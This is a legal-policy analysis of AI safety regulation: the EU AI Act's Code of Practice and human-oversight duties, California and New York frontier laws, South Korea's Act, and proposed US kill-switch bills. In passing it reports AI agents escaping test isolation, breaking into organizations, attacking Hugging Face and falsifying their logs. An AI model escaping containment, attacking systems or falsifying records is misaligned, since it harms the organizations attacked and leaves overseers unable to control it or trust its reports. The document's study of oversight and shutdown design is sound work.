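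The duties continue after release. The company must monitor how Heron behaves in use and revise the report if an incident, a near miss, further training or access to new tools undermines the report's reasoning. While Heron remains among its most capable models, the company must normally send the AI Office an update every six months. The company decides for itself whether a later model is "similarly safe or safer", and if so, it can do without outside evaluators for that model. To qualify, the later model must not score noticeably higher than Heron on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for things to go wrong.

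### Who has signed and what the others must show

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to this section. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

Companies that rejected the Code still owe the duties in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. In practice, this makes the Code a benchmark for these companies too. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

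Signatories get simpler supervision in return, because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. It also promised not to treat every delay as a breach if a new signatory needed time to put the measures in place. A company may withdraw its signature at any time. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had breached Article 55.

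AI models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

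The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

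That figure probably overstates how many companies had to answer questions about dangerous models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the Commission did not name its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

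The August requests were probably legally binding, as Mondaq says, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are stricter, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request made under Article 91.

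The Commission followed up in early November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organizations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for self-assessment, because a company cannot assess behaviour it has not noticed.

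*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on November 24.

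Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not imposed any fines over the incidents.

The Commission may struggle to check what companies tell it. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. In Heron's case, the 40 staff could probably repeat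 the replication test, but they would find it much harder to show that the company had chosen the wrong scenarios or too narrow a margin. They also have many other models to supervise.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, and how the company reviews both before release. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

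Unlike Measure 4.2, SB 53 does not require a company to find the risk acceptable, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose Heron's developer is large enough for the law to apply. The company complies by doing what it promised in its own framework. If the framework sets a threshold at a model replicating itself in 40% of attempts, the promised response could be extra monitoring or withholding the model. A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk, which is a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and competitors can see what a company has left out.

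New York's RAISE Act will work much like California's law because of amendments made in 2026. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition. CSIS notes that the final version also uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

These thresholds leave out many models that the EU covers. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization, that three models exceeded 10^26 operations as of May 2026 and about fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish such figures, so the true numbers are probably higher. If Heron were in the second group, its developer would have to give the AI Office a full assessment but would have no duties under the California and New York laws.

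### South Korea's lifecycle duties

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI systems trained using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. The company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

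This duty is broader than California's in one respect, because the company must reduce the risk regardless of what its published policy says. But the article does not mention loss of control or define an acceptable level of risk, so much depends on the ministry's guidance. The penalties are also mild for a company that can afford to train such a model. The ministry can order the company to correct a violation, and if the company ignores the order, it faces a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

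### Internal use before release

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents like the one in July, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

The argument against coverage is that nobody owes the duties in Article 55 for Heron until it reaches the market. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The Code is voluntary, so it cannot extend the law, and it requires the full assessment and the Model Report only in connection with release.

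Those who think the Act does apply can point to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development". Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Code commits signatories to manage risks both before and after a model goes on the market, and its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports Virkkunen's position that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions.

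Defenders of the exclusions can answer that companies go on developing models after release, so the word "development" keeps some meaning even if the duty begins only on the day of sale. Recital 97 is difficult for both sides because it states that the obligations should always apply, then shortly afterwards repeats the exemption for research.

Whether these duties apply depends largely on what counts as the same model. Companies often test a version of a commercial model with its safeguards removed. The Code treats such versions as part of the model, and the risk assessment has to cover them. The argument that the duties apply is strong if an unprotected version of a model already on sale escapes during a test, but weak for a research model that the company never intends to sell.

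Before its release, Heron falls somewhere between the two. Once the company sells it, the Commission can ask how the company dealt with the risks of development. But an agent could escape months before the sale, when the Commission's authority to intervene is much less clear. No court has ruled on the question.

Besides using an unreleased model for research, a company might use it internally to write the software for its commercial products. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that relied on Heron to build its main product would struggle to claim this exemption.

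SB 53 is clearer about internal use. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively internally. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

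These rules cover the setting of the July incident but might not have prevented it. The law doesn't define "extensively", and a quarterly summary does little to stop agents that escape over a weekend. California's duty is weak but plainly applies to internal use. The EU's duty is stronger, but it may not cover internal use.

South Korea's Basic Act may not cover a model that a company keeps to itself, despite the word "lifecycle". The Act defines an AI developer as a company that develops AI and provides it, so the company could argue that it does not provide anything. It could make a similar argument in the EU, that the model never reached the market.

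### What companies promise in their own frameworks

The largest developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and legislators borrowed from those frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found substantial agreement between company frameworks and the Code. However, this agreement is only limited evidence of what companies do in practice. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

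The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. These thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The framework puts autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards in separate "research categories", which do not have such thresholds. The Code requires measurable tiers for loss of control, so OpenAI accepted a stricter duty by signing it than its own framework sets. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

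Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related clause that allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

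A serious argument for such clauses is that if only the careful companies stop, the least careful one will build the most capable model, and the world may be no safer. But each company can make this argument about the others, and then none of them stops. A company also has a commercial interest in concluding that its rivals are close behind.

Measure 4.2 of the Code makes no exception for competition, so if Anthropic or OpenAI found the risk from a model unacceptable, it would have to hold the model back even if a rival went ahead. In California, a promise to pause is enforceable only while it is in the framework the company publishes under SB 53, and the company can remove it. The Code's requirement is harder to avoid, because a company that withdrew its signature would still be subject to Article 55. A company could more easily avoid it by setting its risk tiers so high that it never finds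 the risk unacceptable. The AI Office would then have to show that the tiers were wrong.

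## Human oversight of high-risk AI systems

The duties to assess risk fall mostly on the developers of the most capable models. For AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical care, the EU's AI Act relies instead on a person who watches the system while it runs and can overrule or stop it. Article 14 requires the system's provider to make this oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint the person, but neither duty applies yet.

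Suppose a supermarket chain receives 4,000 applications for 50 jobs. It buys a screening agent from a recruitment software company, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The agent reads applications on a job board, orders background checks from an outside service, ranks the candidates, and emails rejections and invitations from the chain's own account. Recruitment is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system and the chain is its deployer.

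### What the provider must build

The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight has to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software company might cap the number of rejections the agent can send in an hour and tell the chain to have a recruiter review a sample every day.

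The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
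- Intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

All five are subject to the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its system needs less.

The first item is already difficult for agents because their competence is uneven. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent identified what employees wanted to drink and found suppliers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An overseer who checked only its purchasing would have had no reason to distrust its prices.

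Article 14's strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. For hiring, the Act does not specify how many people must check a decision, or whether every decision must be checked.

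*Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to addressing a system that resists its overseer. It calls for oversight measures that, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and ensure that the system responds to its human operator. The cap on rejections would be such a constraint if the email server enforced it and the agent had no access to the server's settings. A cap written only into the agent's instructions would not qualify, because the agent could ignore it. But Article 14 does not mention such constraints, and a recital creates no duty of its own.

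### A halt in a safe state

The stop procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state. Perez adds that the clause leaves open who may stop the system and when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

His simplest comparison is with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and the danger is usually obvious, but a sudden halt can injure riders. Stopping the screening agent poses a similar problem. If a recruiter stops it halfway through the applications, it may have sent 1,900 rejections but no invitations, with hundreds of background checks still under way. A safe state could mean only that the agent sends nothing more, or it could also require the agent to cancel the pending checks and list everyone it has rejected, so the recruiter can decide what to do next.

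Article 14 gives the narrower reading some support, since it lists the power to reverse an output separately. But that reading would allow a provider to treat a halt as safe even when nobody can tell which applicants the agent has dealt with. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that returning a system to an earlier safe state may be impossible once an agent has taken irreversible actions. For instance, the chain can withdraw a rejection, but the applicant may have already taken another job.

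European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for high-risk systems that may settle some of this. Gardhouse and colleagues reported that the standards were due in the last quarter of 2026. The standard covering accuracy offers metrics and methods but no threshold that a system must reach. If the standards also set no threshold for stopping a system, each provider will largely decide for itself what counts as safe.

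A well-designed stop button helps only if someone presses it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Anyone there could have stopped the escalator, but it was nobody's job in particular. The AI Act addresses this problem by requiring deployers to assign oversight to specific people.

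### From the provider's documents to the deployer's staff

The provider must plan for human oversight before it sells a high-risk system. Annex IV requires its technical documentation to assess the oversight measures needed under Article 14. The provider must also give deployers instructions for use that describe these measures and are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. For most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the provider checks its own compliance, so it can sell a screening agent without any outside body having tested its stop button.

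Article 26 requires the supermarket chain, as the deployer, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to stop the agent can do little to oversee it. The chain must also tell its workers' representatives before it uses such a system on staff, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Applicants who know this are more likely to question a strange rejection, which may first alert the chain to a fault.

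Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two sets of duties. In their reading, the provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer only has to observe the system and suspend it when a risk appears, and nothing clearly obliges it to carry out the more complex measures. This reading may be too pessimistic. The European Commission's *Article 26* preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to imply that the deployer will implement them. If the software company's instructions call for a daily sample, a chain that never takes one would struggle to claim that it followed them. The gap is more serious where the instructions are vague.

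The chain must suspend use of the agent if it has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, without waiting for proof of harm. A recruiter noticing that the agent has rejected nearly every applicant over 55 might give it such a reason. The chain must also inform the software company and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, which may be few if the agent runs on the software company's servers.

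According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*, the software company, as provider, must act immediately if it has reason to think that its system breaks the rules. It must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform deployers. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall can include disabling the copies that customers already use. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes at once, together with the deployer that reported it. A problem noticed by one recruiter could therefore lead the provider to disable the agent for every customer. The authority can also order measures if the companies do too little.

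### When the duties begin

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them, largely because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists a start date of December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes employment in the first group, so the rules will apply to the screening agent from December 2027.

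Under Article 111(2), the Act's rules generally apply to a system already on the market only once its design has changed significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the rules take effect. The benefit may not last long for agents, though, because companies often replace an agent's underlying model with a newer one. Whether that counts as a significant design change will probably become an important question.

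Human oversight rules are less uniform for products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new clause that lets the European Commission limit Article 14 and related duties for some products, where the products' own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones. Article 14 does not apply directly to another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft.

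### Why a coding agent may fall outside Article 14

Whether Article 14 applies to a system depends on what people use it for. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a far more capable agent that writes software usually is not, because software development is not a listed use. Even if a coding agent with access to a company's servers could delete a customer database in seconds, Article 14 would not require its provider to include a stop button.

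Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their systems narrowly. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 are meant to prevent this, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A general office assistant could therefore fall under Article 14, while an agent that its provider consistently offers only for programming probably would not.

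Suppose the supermarket chain's own staff then use that coding agent to rank applicants. The chain has changed the agent's intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties in Article 14. Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access. The original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk uses. The chain could then be responsible for overseeing a system that it does not understand and cannot inspect.

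The rules on the most capable models do not fill this gap. The Code of Practice treats weak human oversight as a source of systemic risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found that it does not discuss specific controls for agents, such as model-level emergency stops. Article 14 would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July, even if its duties had already been in force, because the agents were attacking computer systems in an internal test, which is not a listed use.

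The high-risk rules do cover some internal use, however. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, even if it never sells it. If the supermarket chain built a screening agent for its own recruiters, it would be both provider and deployer. No equally clear rule covers a model that its developer keeps in-house.

### Who can stop the screening agent

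If a recruiter sees that the agent the chain bought is rejecting qualified older applicants, she can disregard its ranking, reverse individual rejections and press the stop button. The chain can also revoke the agent's access to the email account, which would prevent further messages even if the button failed. These measures affect only this chain.

The software company can disable the agent for all its customers, and Article 20 may require it to. The developer of the underlying model can cut off the company's access, but this would also stop every other product the company runs on the model. Articles 14 and 20 do not require the model developer to do so.

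The job board and the background-check service can block the agent's accounts. They may notice a problem first, for instance if the agent orders the same check 300 times. But they are neither providers nor deployers, so these rules do not require them to monitor the agent or warn anyone. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July.

After someone presses the stop button, the background-check service may go on processing the agent's orders, and the job board may still display applications as rejected. To bring the agent to a halt in a safe state, the software company needs a way to cancel those orders and correct those records. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and suppliers of tools or services that the system uses or integrates, so that the provider can comply with the Act. It would be sensible for this agreement to include a right to cancel orders, but the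 Act does not specifically require one.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, already in force, has a comparable duty. Article 34 requires companies that develop or offer "high-impact" AI to ensure that people manage and supervise it. They must also have plans for managing risks and protecting users, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, and keep records of their safety measures. High-impact AI includes systems that make or inform important decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending decisions, so the screening agent would probably qualify.

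The Korean duty is much less detailed than the European one. Article 34 doesn't list what the supervisor must be able to do, and it doesn't require a stop button. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so a supermarket chain that merely uses a screening agent may have no duty under the article. In the EU, the chain would have to appoint a competent overseer.

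China's 2026 guidelines, TC260-005, address maintaining human control and intervening in emergencies. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and its guidance does not bind companies as a statute would. It can still matter in practice, since Chinese regulators used an earlier document in the series, TC260-003, as a benchmark when they reviewed generative AI services for registration.

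### Whether overseers catch errors

All these rules assume that a competent person will notice when the system is wrong, but experiments give reason to doubt this. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants who worked alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

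This is close to the supermarket's situation. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Even participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed its bias. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status, which modestly supports the training that Article 26 requires.

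Expertise also only partly protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

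In both studies, the overseer made one decision at a time and had enough information to do so. The participants also knew less about their system's weaknesses than Article 14 would require. An overseer with good instructions might do better, but one who has watched an agent perform well for six months might do worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring is especially hard to sustain because attention drifts and anomalies begin to look normal.

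### Can people oversee an agent in advance?

Several researchers argue that Article 14 assumes a form of control that does not suit agents. One difficulty is that agents can work faster than people can check. If the screening agent processes 4,000 applications in an hour, a recruiter who spends one minute on each would need almost 67 hours to check them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that Article 14 assumes that an overseer can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse its actions.

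Checking each action separately may also miss violations. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that two harmless steps can add up to a violation. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to send email, but it could leak the database's contents if it reads them and then emails a stranger. Two agents at a bank could together break a rule by passing on information about a pending deal, even if each stayed within its own permissions. A person who sees only the last step is unlikely to notice the violation.

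Asking a person to approve an AI agent's important actions helps, but Kaptein and colleagues doubt that it is a general solution. Many agents together produce more requests than people can review carefully, and hurried reviewers approve requests without really checking them. The agent may also have broken a rule before the request arrives. The paper proposes software outside the agent that checks each proposed step against everything the agent has done so far. It reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu, so the proposal still needs independent testing.

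Baum and colleagues respond to the objection about speed by moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. The person in charge sets out what the agent may do, which values it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and revises the rules for the next run. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, while a monthly review would come too late to prevent a breach of confidence. The research leader might instead let the agent schedule meetings freely but require it to refer anything about unpublished work to her.

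This approach fits parts of Article 14 well. The provider may build oversight measures into a system before selling it, and recital 73 recommends constraints that the system cannot override. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use and, where appropriate, interrupt it. Limits set in advance therefore cannot replace the overseer or the stop procedure. Baum and colleagues accept this and treat advance limits and oversight during use as complements.

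A harder problem is that rules written in advance work only if someone foresaw what could go wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues make this point about automatic kill switches, whose triggers someone must specify beforehand. It also applies to conditions for handing a decision back to a human. But some limits avoid the problem. A rule that the screening agent may never send a rejection without approval works whether the fault is age bias, a misread CV or something nobody has thought of.

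Limits also fail if the agent gets around them. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in July, but many of them escaped. Later inspection depends on accurate records, and some of those agents falsified theirs. The software company should therefore enforce the rule on rejections through an email system that the agent cannot change, and keep the logs where the agent cannot edit them.

With 4,000 applicants for 50 jobs, nearly every decision is a rejection, so under such a rule the recruiter would again have to approve thousands of them. She could approve them in batches after checking a sample, which would save time but miss some errors. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks", and the software company has to decide, at least at first, how large the sample should be.

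## Duties to be able to shut a system down

The EU's postponed stop procedure covers AI systems in sensitive uses and regulated products, not the most capable models as such. Since 2024, US lawmakers have proposed several times to require developers of these models to maintain a shutdown capability, meaning the technical and organizational ability to stop a model. None of the proposals has become law. Perez observes that US state AI laws instead deal with reporting, assessment and disclosure. He also found that leading developers' safety frameworks don't provide for halting a model that is already running.

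Legislatures have long required that people be able to stop other machines. Perez's oldest American example is an 1893 law in which Congress required railroads to fit brakes that let the engineer control a train's speed. But it is much harder to tell whether an AI model has stopped than whether a train has. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that AI has no red button for shutting it down. A company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers. A law therefore has to specify what must stop and who must be able to stop it.

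### California's SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) came closest to becoming law. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt.

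Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Because the duty began before training, it would have applied even if the company never released the model. It would have covered a research model used only by the company's staff, like the one behind most of the July 2026 attack, if the model was large enough.

A full shutdown meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and their derivatives that the developer controlled. For example, if a developer ran a model on its own servers, hosted an adapted version for a bank, and had let a university download a copy, it would have needed a way to stop the first two but not the university's copy.

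Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control after developers of open models objected to a broader one. Those developers publish their models for anyone to download and cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, so they could have complied with the broader duty only by not publishing. The narrower duty met their objection, but it excludes copies outside the developer's control, which are the hardest to stop.

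The bill also required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes this as part of the bill's "know your customer" requirements. It would have let a second company stop a training run if the developer could not or would not. It would have been less useful against a finished model, which needs far less computing power to run than to train and can move to another provider.

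A full shutdown can itself do harm. If a power company uses a model to balance its grid, a developer that stops every copy at once could cause a blackout. SB 1047 would therefore have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement was sensible, but it left a hard decision to developers, who might not know which of their customers ran a power grid.

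In vetoing the bill, Newsom objected that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. His reasons for the veto were not specific to the shutdown duty.

Newsom had a point about smaller models, since a small system that controls a chemical plant may need a reliable stop more than a large chatbot does. But this is a better argument for extending the duty to risky uses than for exempting the largest models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers models based on computing power and doesn't require a shutdown capability.

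### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would create a similar duty at the federal level. It would not bind companies directly. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to issue a rule that requires companies to maintain the capability to do four things:

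- Stop inference, which means stopping the model from processing requests.
- End users' access to the system.
- Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky.
- Shut the system down.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as also requiring developers to be able to throttle their systems. But the bill's text requires the Secretary only to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could consider the scheme and still require only the four basic measures.

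Graduated measures matter because a company will hesitate to act if its only option is a complete shutdown. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It could shut off all access, but it couldn't reliably block only the users covered by the order.

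The bill doesn't specify how fast a shutdown must be. Unless CISA's rule set a time limit, a company that needs three days to shut down its model could argue that it has the required capability. The bill also doesn't expressly require companies to test the shutdown before an emergency. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days of enactment, which could be up to three months after the binding rule is due.

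#### Which companies the duty would cover

The bill's threshold of $100 million in computing depends on current cloud prices. When those prices fall, a system near the threshold could stop being covered without becoming less capable.

The revenue condition is stranger, because the $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a company released its first large model in March 2028, the model would have earned nothing in 2027. The company would then have no duty to be able to shut it down until 2029 at the earliest, even though developers know least about how a model behaves in use in the first months after its release. An established company would probably not avoid the duty this way, because "such technology" can be read to include its older models.

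A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure businesses that only use AI. But the threshold could leave some safety risks uncovered, since a young company with a highly capable model may earn very little. The bill also exempts anyone who operates a system or makes it available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

CISA could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for cyberattacks or weapons. But a less concerned administration could use the same power to narrow the definitions.

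The bill's most important gap is that it does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be partly due to timing. The draft that Lieu published is dated July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked the company. The incident cannot have shaped that draft, though it may explain why the sponsors introduced the bill when they did.

#### Penalties and prospects

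A company that failed to maintain the shutdown capability could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Over a year, the penalty could reach $730 million, more than a company at the revenue threshold earns from its models. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

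AI safety advocacy groups welcomed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and much of the controversy is about that power rather than the companies' duty to be able to shut down their models.

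The bill was still in committee in late November. TechTarget reports that some companies have begun to ask for similar capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors. Such a contract protects the customer that negotiated it, but not anyone else the system might harm.

### Two bills of September 2026

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act. He said it would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch into it. The company would decide when to use the switch, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the government could order its use.

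On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his argument that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and that doctors might have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

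Paul's example is not entirely fair, because Kennedy's duty was aimed at companies that sell advanced models, not at doctors. But if the prescription software runs on such a model, the software will stop working when the model is shut down, and the doctor will need another way to check for dangerous combinations of drugs. A duty to install a switch doesn't protect the people who depend on the system unless someone is also required to prepare a backup.

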